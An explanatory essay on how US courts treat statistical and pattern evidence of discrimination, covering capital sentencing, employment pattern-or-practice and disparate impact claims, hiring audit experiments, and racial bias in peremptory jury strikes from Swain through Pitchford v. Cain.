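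Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that the defendant did not have to prove that race had affected his own sentence. The Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishment, and the Court had earlier struck down death sentences because the system created too great a risk of arbitrariness, without asking whether each defendant's own sentence was arbitrary. On this view, the injury was being sentenced under such a system. Brennan found it intolerable to have a better-than-even chance that race had decided the sentence. He also thought Georgia's history made the statistics more believable. The state's 1861 criminal code had made death the automatic sentence for murder by Black defendants but not by anyone else.

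The majority answered that people could then challenge any punishment over any unexplained disparity, even one linked to a defendant's looks. Brennan called this "a fear of too much justice". Powell suggested that McCleskey take his argument to legislatures. In 2020, California's legislature let defendants rely on statistics without proving anyone's intent. Georgia had executed McCleskey in 1991. Powell later said this was the vote he most wished he could change, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*.

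### Why one plaintiff can't use the presumption

If a woman rejected by the delivery company sues alone, federal appeals courts don't let her use proof of a pattern to make the company show that her own rejection was lawful. In *Chin v. Port Authority of New York & New Jersey* (2012), Asian American employees said the Port Authority had denied them promotions because of their race, and a jury found for seven of them. The Second Circuit held that the trial court should not have let the jury use the pattern-or-practice method, because this was a private suit and not a class action. Every other appeals court to consider the question had reached the same conclusion, according to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2012). The judges still upheld the finding of discrimination and ordered a new trial only on damages.

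The courts' main reason is that Title VII gives an individual a claim for what the employer did to her, and she keeps the burden of persuasion in that claim. Applying the *Teamsters* presumption would shift that burden to the employer. In a 2013 arbitration case, the Second Circuit described the pattern-or-practice approach as a method of proving disparate treatment, not a "freestanding cause of action", as Class Defense Blog's *Second Circuit Reverses Denial of Individual Arbitration in Title VII Class Action* (2013) reports. An employee who had agreed to arbitrate her own claims therefore couldn't insist on a class action so that she could use that method.

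A rejected woman is 25 percent likely to have lost a job to bias whether she sues alone or with the 79 others, and the company has the same records in both cases, yet this rule gives only the group the presumption. The best justification for this odd result is practical. In a class action or a government suit, one long trial about the whole company settles the question for everyone, and the court can match the relief to the number of jobs lost. If the women sued one by one, each could demand that same trial, and each could win full damages on a 25 percent likelihood.

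Pattern evidence is also a poor fit when the defendant is an individual rather than an organization. In *Gould v. Chamberlin* (2012), the Second Circuit held that the method was ill-suited to proving claims against individual state officials. An institution's overall record may be strong evidence of bias without showing which officials were biased, and a supervisor who made a few of the decisions may have made them fairly.

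### How the pattern still helps an individual

A plaintiff who can't use the presumption can still use the statistics as evidence, and although they don't prove her case alone, they can make a modest piece of individual evidence sufficient. Suppose the manager asked one of the rejected women who would look after her children, and suppose he was six times as likely to ask this if her sex would decide the outcome as he was if it wouldn't. Based on the pattern alone, the odds that bias caused her rejection are 1 to 3, or 25 percent. The question multiplies these odds by six, to 6 to 3, which is a probability of 67 percent. At a company where 5 percent of rejections result from bias, the same question would raise the probability to only 24 percent.

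Other employees' experiences can be used in a similar way. Sprint dismissed Ellen Mendelsohn in 2002 during company-wide job cuts, and she sued for age discrimination. She wanted five former employees to testify that Sprint had discriminated against them too. None of them had worked in her group or under her supervisors, according to Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court Holds That No Per Se Rule Governs Admissibility* (2008). The trial judge excluded their testimony, which lawyers call "me too" evidence.

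In *Sprint/United Management Co. v. Mendelsohn* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that such testimony is neither always admissible nor always inadmissible. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the answer depends on many factors, including how closely the evidence relates to the plaintiff's "circumstances and theory of the case", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Finds No Per Se Rule Against 'Me, Too' Evidence*. What other supervisors did would be relevant if Mendelsohn's theory was that senior executives wanted older workers gone, but much less so if she blamed only her own supervisor's prejudice. A shared policy or superior can connect one decision to the others, and the majority in *Wal-Mart* found that connection missing.

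### Testing employers with invented applicants

Statistics about a market have the same limitation as statistics about a company. Since the early 2000s, economists have sent employers thousands of fictitious applications with randomly assigned names, and have repeatedly found that applications with distinctively Black names receive fewer callbacks on average. The average doesn't show which employers discriminate. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2021) introduced a way to estimate which ones do.

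They reanalyzed three experiments. In the first, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four applications to each of 1,112 job openings in Boston and Chicago, two with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names. In the second, John Nunley and colleagues sent four applications to each of 2,305 openings for college graduates. The third tested sex discrimination in Mexico City, with eight applications for each of 802 jobs.

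Suppose an employer has two white and two Black applicants and calls back only the white ones. An unbiased employer who calls back half of all applicants would do this one time in sixteen, so the result alone is weak evidence. How strongly it suggests bias depends on how common discrimination is among similar employers.

Kline and Walters estimated how common discrimination is from the way callbacks cluster by job. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, white applicants had an average callback chance of 9.4 percent. If that chance had been the same at every job, both white applicants would have heard back from about 0.9 percent of jobs. The estimates put the figure at nearly 5 percent, so some employers must be much more likely to call than others. Similar comparisons between white and Black applicants show how much the racial gap varies from job to job.

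Most jobs barely discriminated and a few discriminated heavily. At least 13 percent of the jobs in Boston and Chicago treated Black applicants worse, and about 17 percent of those in the Nunley experiment. In the Nunley data, at least 85 percent of jobs that called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. That figure depends on the statistical assumptions, and is 62 percent under a simpler model in which jobs either discriminate to a fixed degree or not at all.

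Kline and Walters used the simpler model to work out how a regulator might use such tests. With four applications per job, a regulator who investigated only jobs with at least an 80 percent chance of discrimination would investigate almost no one. A conventional significance test at the 1 percent level would flag more employers, but most of the accusations would be false. With ten applications per job, the regulator could catch about 7.5 percent of the jobs where employers discriminate while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. If employers discriminated in 1,700 of 10,000 jobs, the regulator would catch about 128 of those and falsely accuse at most 17 others. The accusations would be fairly reliable, but the regulator would miss more than nine in ten of the jobs where employers discriminate.

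The obvious remedy is to test the same employer many more times. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They applied to up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications per job. Black names reduced the chance of hearing from the employer within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

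In one experiment, researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a threshold at which no more than 5 percent of findings should be wrong. At least 22 of the 23 findings should be correct, but the method doesn't identify which one might be wrong. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), a follow-up based on the same experiment, grades companies by the severity of their bias and estimates how reliable the grades are.

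Even a correct finding that a company discriminates doesn't show that any one decision was biased. Kline and colleagues could show only that there was discrimination in at least 20 percent of the jobs at the 23 companies. The true share may be much higher, but a Black applicant whom one of these companies ignored can't assume that race was the reason. Kline and colleagues also thought it unclear whether such evidence alone would win a disparate treatment case. A regulator could more safely use it to decide where to look for emails, witnesses and real applicants. The experiments' great advantage over hiring records is that better qualifications can't explain the gap, because the names were assigned at random.

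### Is a high probability enough?

McCleskey's 59 percent would exceed the ordinary civil standard of proof, but Powell treated it as no evidence about McCleskey's own case. Philosophers have debated for decades whether this makes sense. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a standard example in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). A taxi runs a driver off the road at night, and the only evidence is that six of the town's ten taxis belong to Red Cab. It is 60 percent likely that a Red Cab taxi did it, yet most people think Red Cab shouldn't have to pay. They are more willing to make it pay if a witness says the taxi was red, even if the witness is right only 60 percent of the time.

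Thomson's explanation was that the taxi's color helps cause the witness's testimony, while Red Cab's market share has nothing to do with who caused this accident. A court that relied on market share and got the right answer would have done so by luck.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher asked in 2012 whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant hadn't done it. If the cab had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have reported another color, while Red Cab's market share would have been the same. They doubted that courts should care about this difference for its own sake, but thought it mattered for incentives. If Red Cab has to pay whenever its market share is high enough, its drivers gain little by driving carefully.

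Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), asked instead what would need explaining if the verdict were wrong. If a witness's testimony is false, there must be some reason, such as bad light or a lie. But if the verdict rested only on the share of taxis that are red, and the taxi was one of the four in ten that are not, nothing needs explaining.

The usual objection to all three is that ignoring the numbers causes more mistakes. In 100 such accidents, a court that always ruled for Red Cab would be wrong about 60 times, and one that always ruled against it would be wrong about 40 times. But all 40 of those mistakes would be made against Red Cab, and its competitors would never pay damages for the accidents they caused.

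These theories fit the law's treatment of patterns surprisingly well. The manager's bias caused the shortfall in the delivery company's total, the total would have been different without it, and the company can avoid liability by hiring fairly. The total therefore differs from a market share, and a finding against the company as a whole passes both Thomson's and Enoch's tests. Smith's test is harder to apply, because even a very long run of bad luck arguably needs no special explanation. But the company has failed to give any lawful reason for the total, and that failure would need explaining if the company were innocent.

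A finding that one particular woman lost her job to bias does not pass, because the total would have looked almost the same if she had been one of the 60. Likewise, the statewide figures would barely have changed if the twelve jurors in McCleskey's case had ignored race completely. That is a better reason for Powell's conclusion about the jurors than any doubt about the size of the disparity. It is a much weaker reason for excusing a prosecutor's office with a long record of its own.

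Enoch's argument about incentives also supports dividing the loss. The company pays for 20 jobs if it wrongly withheld 20 and nothing if it withheld none, so it has the right incentive to stop discriminating even though nobody learns who the 20 women were. This works only when the remedy can be divided. A court can award a quarter of a year's pay, but it can't divide a promotion or a death sentence.

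## How do courts judge a series of discretionary choices by one person?

In American jury selection, the judge and the lawyers question a panel of citizens, and each side may ask the judge to remove people for a stated reason such as bias. According to the U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, there is no limit on these challenges for cause. Each side also has a limited number of peremptory challenges, or strikes, which remove people without a stated reason.

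A prosecutor may strike a potential juror over a frown or a hunch, and can nearly always find an acceptable reason afterwards. In that respect, strikes are even harder to question than hiring decisions. But one prosecutor usually makes all of the prosecution's strikes, in a short time and for one case. This mostly avoids the problem in *McCleskey* and *Wal-Mart*, where the figures combined the choices of many people who had never met.

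### A pattern almost nobody could prove

An Alabama court sentenced Robert Swain, a Black man, to death for rape. The prosecutor had struck all six Black men available for the jury. Panels in criminal cases in Talladega County included six or seven Black men on average, but no Black man had served on a trial jury there since about 1950.

In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Swain's conviction. The majority held that courts must presume a prosecutor's strikes in any one case are meant to produce a fair jury, even if they remove every Black prospective juror. Otherwise prosecutors would have to justify each strike, and the strikes would no longer be peremptory. A defendant might overcome the presumption only by showing that a prosecutor removed Black jurors "in case after case", whatever the crime and whoever the defendant was.

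Swain had evidence of fifteen years of all-white juries, but the majority thought this proved too little about the prosecutor. Defense lawyers in Alabama had twice as many strikes as the prosecution, and some had agreed to remove Black jurors or preferred juries without them. The record didn't show who had struck whom. The objection is fair, because a total produced by both sides doesn't show what either side did. But to answer it, Swain's lawyers would have had to reconstruct, trial by trial, the strikes of a prosecutor who had held office since 1953.

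Later defendants likewise had to find out the race of the defendants in many old trials, the race of everyone on the panels, and which side had struck each person. Many courts didn't record jurors' race or transcribe the questioning. The U.S. Supreme Court later acknowledged in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) that the burden in such courts was "insurmountable".

In a separate opinion in *Batson*, Justice Thurgood Marshall collected figures showing patterns of strikes against Black jurors in the few places where someone had counted them. In 100 felony trials in Dallas County, Texas, in 1983 and 1984, prosecutors struck 405 of the 467 eligible Black jurors, or 87 percent.

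### One trial can be enough

When Kentucky tried James Batson, a Black man, the prosecutor struck all four Black people on the jury panel. The judge remarked that lawyers could "strike anybody they want to". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected *Swain*'s standard of proof and held that a defendant may rely on the strikes at his own trial, without evidence from other trials. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that requiring several people to suffer discrimination before one could object would be inconsistent with equal protection.

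*Batson* has three steps, which resemble those of *McDonnell Douglas*. The defendant first points to facts that suggest the prosecutor struck jurors because of race. The prosecutor must then give a neutral explanation related to the case. The explanation need not justify a challenge for cause, but the prosecutor can't just deny a bad motive or say that Black jurors would side with a Black defendant. The judge then decides whether the defendant has proved purposeful discrimination.

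A single trial can be strong evidence of bias if enough Black people are on the list of potential jurors. Kentucky's rules gave the two sides a list of 28 names, from which the prosecutor could strike six. If four of the 28 were Black, random strikes would remove all four about once in 1,400 trials. If only one were Black, random strikes would remove that person 21 percent of the time, so a single such strike is weak evidence. Striking the only Black person at five such trials in a row would be much stronger evidence, because chance would produce that run about once in 2,200 attempts.

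*Swain* was therefore right that a pattern across trials can reveal discrimination that one trial doesn't, but wrong to require that pattern even when a single trial provided enough evidence. Under *Batson*, discrimination can still go unproven when a single trial provides too little evidence. Marshall pointed out that courts in states with similar rules had found no prima facie case when only two or three Black jurors were available and the prosecutor struck them all.

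### Why thin reasons succeed

Marshall also predicted that the second step would be too easy for prosecutors to satisfy. Prosecutors had already told courts that a juror seemed "uncommunicative", "never cracked a smile" or had a son about the defendant's age. He doubted that judges could second-guess such reasons. He also worried that a prosecutor might sincerely find a Black juror "sullen" for behavior he would not have noticed in a white one.

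The Supreme Court made the second step even easier in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), holding that the reason need not be plausible as long as it is neutral. The prosecutor in that case had objected to a man's long, unkempt hair, mustache and beard. An implausible reason can still fail at the third step, where the trial judge decides whether the prosecutor is being honest. The judge must decide this on the spot, about a lawyer who may appear in the same courtroom every week, and appeals courts rarely overturn the decision.

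Prosecutors sometimes come close to naming race when they explain why they struck a juror. In September 2026 the ACLU of Mississippi asked the state's highest court to consider the claim of Willie Manning, whom Mississippi sentenced to death after a 1994 trial. Prosecutors had struck six of nine Black prospective jurors, and the reasons they gave included that jurors read *Ebony* or *Jet*, magazines aimed at Black readers, or lived in an "extremely bad neighborhood".

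Defendants who appeal seldom win. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (Elisabeth Semel and colleagues, 2020) examined 683 decisions by California's intermediate appeals courts between 2006 and 2018. The courts upheld the objection in 18 of them, or 2.6 percent. *Thirty Years of Disappointment* (Daniel Pollitt and Brittany Warren, 2016) reported that North Carolina's appeals courts had considered 114 such claims on their merits and had never found discrimination against a minority juror when the prosecutor had given a reason for the strike.

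These rates understate how often *Batson* works, because a defendant who wins the objection at trial has nothing to appeal, and some prosecutors presumably hold back for fear of an objection. But North Carolina's courts never found a prosecutor responsible for discrimination, and it is hard to believe that none discriminated. Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien, in *A Stubborn Legacy* (2012), studied 173 capital cases there and found that prosecutors had struck 53 percent of eligible Black jurors and 26 percent of the others. A large gap remained after they controlled for other characteristics, including jurors' doubts about the death penalty. As with McCleskey's figures, the total doesn't show which prosecutors were responsible.

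### Comparing the jurors who stayed

A better way to test a stated reason is to use comparators, as the justices suggested in Percy Green's case. In jury selection, the comparators are the people the prosecutor kept.

The Supreme Court relied on this test in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005). Texas prosecutors had struck ten of the eleven eligible Black panelists at Thomas Miller-El's 1986 murder trial in Dallas County, but only 12 percent of the others. If each Black panelist had also had a 12 percent chance of being struck, the probability of ten or more being struck would have been about six in a billion. This rules out luck, but the difference might be explained by Black panelists having more doubts about the death penalty.

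In *Miller-El v. Dretke*, reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, Justice David Souter found comparisons between individual jurors more powerful than the statistics. A prosecutor struck Billy Jean Fields, a Black man who strongly supported the death penalty. The prosecutor said he struck Fields for saying he could vote for death only if a person could not be rehabilitated, but Fields had said that the chance of rehabilitation wouldn't stop him. Several panelists who were not Black had come closer to the view the prosecutor objected to, and he accepted them without questioning them further. The prosecution also struck Joe Warren, another Black man, who had wondered whether execution spared a murderer from suffering. It accepted at least three other panelists who thought life in prison might be the harsher punishment.

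The majority tested the prosecutors' questions in the same way. Before asking for views on the death penalty, prosecutors described an execution in graphic detail, including the gurney and the injection, to 53 percent of Black panelists but only 6 percent of white ones. Texas explained that the graphic version was for people whose questionnaires showed mixed feelings. But all four Black panelists with mixed feelings heard it, compared with one of the three non-Black panelists with mixed feelings. The other four Black panelists who heard it had not shown mixed feelings. Race matched who heard the graphic version much better than Texas's explanation did.

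Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that a white juror is a fair comparison only if every reason the prosecutor gave for striking the Black juror also applies to the white juror. The majority answered that no two jurors are identical, so Thomas's rule would make *Batson* unworkable. Thomas had a point, because a prosecutor might accept a juror who has doubts about the death penalty, or one whose brother has a criminal record, but not a juror with both. But his rule would let a lawyer defeat any comparison by listing more reasons. A sensible court would ask whether the jurors differ in a way that would matter to a prosecutor who was indifferent to race.

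Comparisons also take a lot of work. Justice Stephen Breyer noted that the litigation over Miller-El's jury had lasted 17 years and involved 23 judges, only six of whom had found a violation.

*Foster v. Chatman* (2016) was a rare check on whether the method gives the right answer. Georgia prosecutors had struck all four remaining Black prospective jurors at Timothy Foster's 1987 murder trial, and the state courts accepted their explanations. Almost twenty years later, Foster obtained the prosecution's file through a public records request. Someone had highlighted the Black panelists' names in green and marked them with a "B". A list headed "definite NO's" had six names, and the first five were the five Black panelists who had qualified for the jury.

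The prosecutor gave eleven reasons for striking Marilyn Garrett, a Black panelist, including her divorce and her age, 34, which he said was too close to Foster's 19. But he had accepted three of four divorced white panelists and eight white panelists under 36, one of them 21. The Court ruled for Foster by seven votes to one. These comparisons were available to the judges in 1987 and suggested that race had motivated the strike, which the prosecution's file later confirmed.

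### The six trials of Curtis Flowers

District attorney Doug Evans prosecuted Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for the same four murders at a furniture store in Winona, Mississippi. Over the six trials, Evans struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have struck, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row in Racial Bias Case*. The figure effectively covers five trials, because no information was available on the race of the prospective jurors at the fifth. At the first four, Evans tried to strike all 36 Black prospective jurors. At the sixth, he accepted the first Black juror and struck the other five.

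Flowers had the kind of evidence that *Swain* required, which hardly anyone could collect. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to reverse his conviction. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on four facts together: the history of the earlier trials, the five strikes at the sixth trial, unequal questioning, and the removal of juror Carolyn Wright. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Flowers v. Mississippi* notes that judges had already found discrimination by Evans in two of the earlier trials.

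At the sixth trial, the prosecution asked the five struck Black jurors 145 questions and the eleven seated white jurors 12. JURIST's *US Supreme Court holds racial bias in jury selection unconstitutional* (2019) gives the averages as 29 and one per juror. Kavanaugh inferred that the prosecution was looking for excuses. Suppose each question has a 5 percent chance of turning up something a prosecutor could use as a reason. The chance of finding at least one is then 77 percent after 29 questions, compared with 5 percent after one. Every reason found this way could be true. The imbalance also prevents a fair comparison later, because nobody learns whether the white jurors would have given the same answers.

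Wright knew several people connected with the case and had once worked at the same store as Flowers's father. Some white jurors also knew members of the Flowers family, but the prosecution didn't ask them follow-up questions. Thomas, dissenting again, thought the differences between Wright and the white jurors justified the strike. For example, the furniture store had once sued her over a debt. Taken alone, her case might have been arguable, but it was much less so after forty other strikes by the same prosecutor. Mississippi dropped the charges against Flowers in 2020.

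Evans accepted one Black juror at the last trial, but this did little to help him. In her 2023 dissent from the Court's refusal to hear *Clark v. Mississippi*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor recalled that the Court had more than once treated such an acceptance as a possible attempt to hide a pattern. If courts looked only for total exclusion, prosecutors would have a reason to accept one Black juror and strike the rest.

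Evans had also prosecuted Terry Pitchford, a Black teenager. Pitchford's accomplice had killed a white store owner during a robbery, and a Mississippi jury sentenced Pitchford to death for his part in the robbery. Evans struck four of the five Black prospective jurors. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), he said he struck them because one had come back 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent crimes, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young unmarried father. The judge called each reason race neutral and moved on. When Pitchford's lawyers raised the subject again, the judge told them their objection was already in the record. Mississippi's highest court then held that Pitchford had given up the chance to show that the reasons were pretexts.

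On May 28, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Pitchford. The majority held that the trial judge had skipped the third step and that it was unreasonable to blame Pitchford for this. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the dissenters, argued that the lawyers had made only a statistical objection at trial and had compared individual jurors too late. Kavanaugh replied in a footnote that such a comparison is often the only way to prove a violation at the third step. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Evans had discriminated.

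### Catching reasons that change sides

The jury cases suggest a general way to test judgment calls, by finding every other case where each of the decision-maker's reasons applied and checking whether it led to the same result. The delivery manager may write truthfully that a woman seemed unsure of her hours. But if 40 men and 40 women seemed unsure, and he rejected 36 of the women and only 10 of the men, that uncertainty can't explain the difference.

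The same method can expose a manager who has several good reasons and picks whichever one favors the man. Suppose that in 60 of his close calls the man had driven the routes before and the woman had warmer references. In another 60 the positions were reversed. The manager may lawfully prefer either quality. If he chooses the candidate with route experience a fraction q of the time, the expected number of men is

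60q + 60(1 − q) = 60

whatever q is. A strong preference for experience helps the men in the first group and hurts them equally in the second. If the manager actually chooses 50 men in the first group, citing their experience, and 48 in the second, citing their references, the total is 98. The standard deviation is at most 5.5, so he has chosen men almost seven standard deviations too often.

The calculation avoids some of the usual argument about the baseline, since nobody has to decide how much experience is worth. But it requires the two groups to be mirror images. If the men had ten more years of experience in the first group and the women only one more in the second, an honest manager might produce the same result. The investigator also needs records of the cases in which the decision-maker didn't use the reason. Evans didn't produce those records, because he asked only one question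 per white juror.

Applying a reason evenly doesn't prove that a prosecutor is unbiased either. He could strike everyone with a relative in prison, knowing that in his county this would remove far more Black jurors than white ones, and a comparison of the jurors he struck with those he kept would show no inconsistency.

### Dropping the question of purpose

Washington State addressed that problem in 2018 with a court rule, General Rule 37. When someone objects to a strike, the judge asks whether an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. This observer is defined as someone who knows that unconscious bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has kept people off juries. If the observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor, the juror stays, and the judge need not find that the lawyer discriminated on purpose.

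The rule tells judges to consider whether the lawyer questioned the struck juror differently from others and whether jurors who gave similar answers stayed. It also presumes that some common reasons for strikes are invalid, including having a close relationship with someone who has a criminal conviction, living in a high-crime neighborhood, and having a child outside marriage. Evans's explanations for three of the four strikes at Pitchford's trial included reasons on that list. California adopted a similar approach for criminal trials starting in 2022.

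Judges will sometimes block an innocent strike under such a rule. This does little harm, because the only result is that a juror whom nobody could remove for cause serves, and the judge doesn't have to find that the lawyer lied. Wrongly finding an employer liable for discrimination does much more harm.

Marshall thought in 1986 that only abolishing peremptory strikes would end discrimination in their use. Breyer urged the Court in *Miller-El* to reconsider them, noting that England holds jury trials without them, and Arizona abolished them in 2022. An employer can't fill its jobs the way a court can seat a jury, almost at random from people who have shown no bias.

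## When is a pattern unlawful without proof of intent?

Washington's jury rule lets a judge act on a suspicious strike without deciding what the lawyer intended. American employment law has allowed something similar since 1971 through disparate impact claims. These claims suit decisions whose motives nobody can discover. The federal government has been trying to limit them since April 2025.

### The power plant in Draper

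The theory comes from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had 95 employees at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Before Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, the company openly kept Black workers in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On the day the law took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for any job outside Labor. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

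In 1960, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Neither test measured the ability to learn a particular job. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule kept working well and winning promotions.

The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose in these requirements, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously against the company, holding that good intent does not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and don't measure the ability to do the job. The justices concluded that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

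### Three steps

Congress wrote the disparate-impact theory into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less harm to the affected group, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

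Unlike in an ordinary disparate treatment case, the employer has to convince the court, because the U.S. Code (2010) defines "demonstrates" to include the burdens of both production and persuasion. But an employer that loses an impact case pays less, because Congress allowed punitive damages and compensation for distress only for intentional discrimination. The court can still order the employer to drop the practice and award back pay.

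Suppose the delivery company's parcels weigh forty kilograms, so its lifting test is job-related. A woman who failed might show that every depot has hand trucks, and that a test with a hand truck would pick equally good drivers while passing many more women. If the company still insists on unaided lifting, it loses the case, whatever its reasons for adopting the test.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII doesn't specify how large the disparity must be. The usual rule of thumb comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted jointly. The guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

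If 180 of 200 men and 36 of 100 women pass the lifting test, their pass rates are 90 percent and 36 percent. The ratio is 36/90, or 0.4, far below 0.8. The ratio for the delivery manager's close calls is even lower, at 0.25, because he chose 240 of 300 men (80 percent) and 60 of 300 women (20 percent).

The four-fifths rule does not account for chance. An employer that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails with a ratio of 0.6, although the gap is less than one standard deviation. An employer that hires 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.83, although the gap is about 14 standard deviations. The guidelines let agencies discount a large gap in a small sample and act on a smaller gap that is statistically and practically significant.

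The result also depends on whether the analyst compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98 percent of men and 92 percent of women pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, yet women fail four times as often as men. The four-fifths rule is therefore useful for deciding which practices to examine, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a practice does.

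### Why judgment calls count

Until 1988, the Supreme Court had applied *Griggs* only to fixed criteria such as tests and diplomas. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the bank teller's case, all eight justices who took part agreed that a plaintiff can also challenge the effects of a system based on personal judgment.

They worried that if impact claims covered only tests, an employer could evade them by adding a short interview and no longer calling the test score decisive, while giving it almost as much weight as before. They also thought that supervisors' subconscious stereotypes could do the same harm as deliberate bias, and that claims requiring proof of intent would not solve this. An impact claim therefore avoids the problem of unconscious motives that *Davis* and *Feeney* left open.

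The justices disagreed about what proof to require. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of them, feared that employers would adopt secret quotas because personal judgments are hard to defend with data. She wanted plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity and support their claim with substantial statistics. She also thought that employers would often find personal judgment easier to justify than a test, since jobs such as management need qualities that tests can't measure.

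Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for three justices, objected that an employer could then escape liability by offering "vague, inoffensive-sounding subjective criteria", which would give careful employers a reason to abandon good tests and rely on generalities. He would have made the employer prove that its subjective process was necessary, for example with studies, expert testimony or a record of successful hires. Blackmun's argument is stronger, because the difficulty of checking a judgment is a reason to require more evidence that it works, and O'Connor's approach would have required less. Congress adopted his view of the burden of proof three years later.

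### Which practice caused the disparity?

At salmon canneries in Alaska, most workers on the canning lines were nonwhite, while better-paid jobs, such as machinist and bookkeeper, went mostly to white people. An appeals court thought this contrast was enough for a prima facie case, but the Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). The Court said the proper comparison, as in *Hazelwood*, was with people qualified for the jobs at issue, and few cannery workers were qualified machinists.

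The U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case mentions a trial finding that shows why the comparison was misleading. The canneries filled many line jobs through a union whose members were predominantly nonwhite. If they had stopped using that union and hired more white line workers, the contrast would have shrunk even if they hired no more nonwhite machinists.

The majority also required plaintiffs to show which hiring practice had caused the disparity, and left them with the burden of persuading the court that the practice lacked a business justification. In 1991 Congress reversed the ruling on that burden but kept the requirement to identify a particular practice, except that a plaintiff may challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. This exception matters a great deal for judgment calls, because a manager who weighs route experience,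 references and hours in his head can't tell a court how many women each factor excluded.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas nonprofit complained that a state agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows impact claims. But it required "robust causality", so that defendants don't have to answer for disparities they did not create, and warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. Although *Watson* lets plaintiffs challenge discretion, the trial judge ruled for Texas in 2016, in part because the nonprofit had blamed the agency's discretion in general without isolating a specific practice.

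### The New Haven firefighters

Impact suits raise a worry about quotas, because an employer can avoid a suit by making its numbers match across groups. In the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city responded to its numbers by throwing out an exam's results instead.

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion in its fire department. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates (58 percent), 6 of 19 Black candidates (32 percent) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20 percent) passed. The Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate, and the Hispanic pass rate was 0.34 times the white rate. The ten top scorers, the only people the city could consider for the eight vacancies, were all white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, then sued for disparate treatment.

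They won by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had rejected the results because of the successful candidates' race, and that it could do so only with a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose an impact case. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative. Raising the weight of the oral part from 40 percent to 70, as someone had suggested, would have let two Black candidates be considered for lieutenant, but there was no evidence that this weighting would choose equally good officers.

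Justice Antonin Scalia agreed but thought the Court had postponed a harder question: how can the government push employers to discriminate by race if it can't do so itself? He wrote that the impact provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales" because they often require employers to look at racial outcomes and act on them.

He had a point about incentives. An employer with a disputed test can pay for a study and risk years of litigation, or it can quietly hire in proportion and avoid a suit. Nobody knows how many employers do the latter, since they will have a respectable reason for each hire. Hiring by quota is itself disparate treatment, the 1991 Act forbids adjusting test scores by race, and under *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) a balanced total is no defense for a discriminatory test. These rules deter quotas only if someone can detect them. An employer can also do what *Griggs* was meant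 to encourage, which is to drop a requirement that doesn't predict job performance.

### A wrong in itself, or a sign of hidden intent?

On one reading of the law, an unjustified disparity is itself the wrong. A Black worker in Draper who could have run a coal conveyor lost the chance because the company required a diploma that had nothing to do with the work. His loss was the same whether the company wanted to exclude him or never thought about him. On this view, motive is irrelevant, and the business necessity test separates harm the employer can justify from harm it can't.

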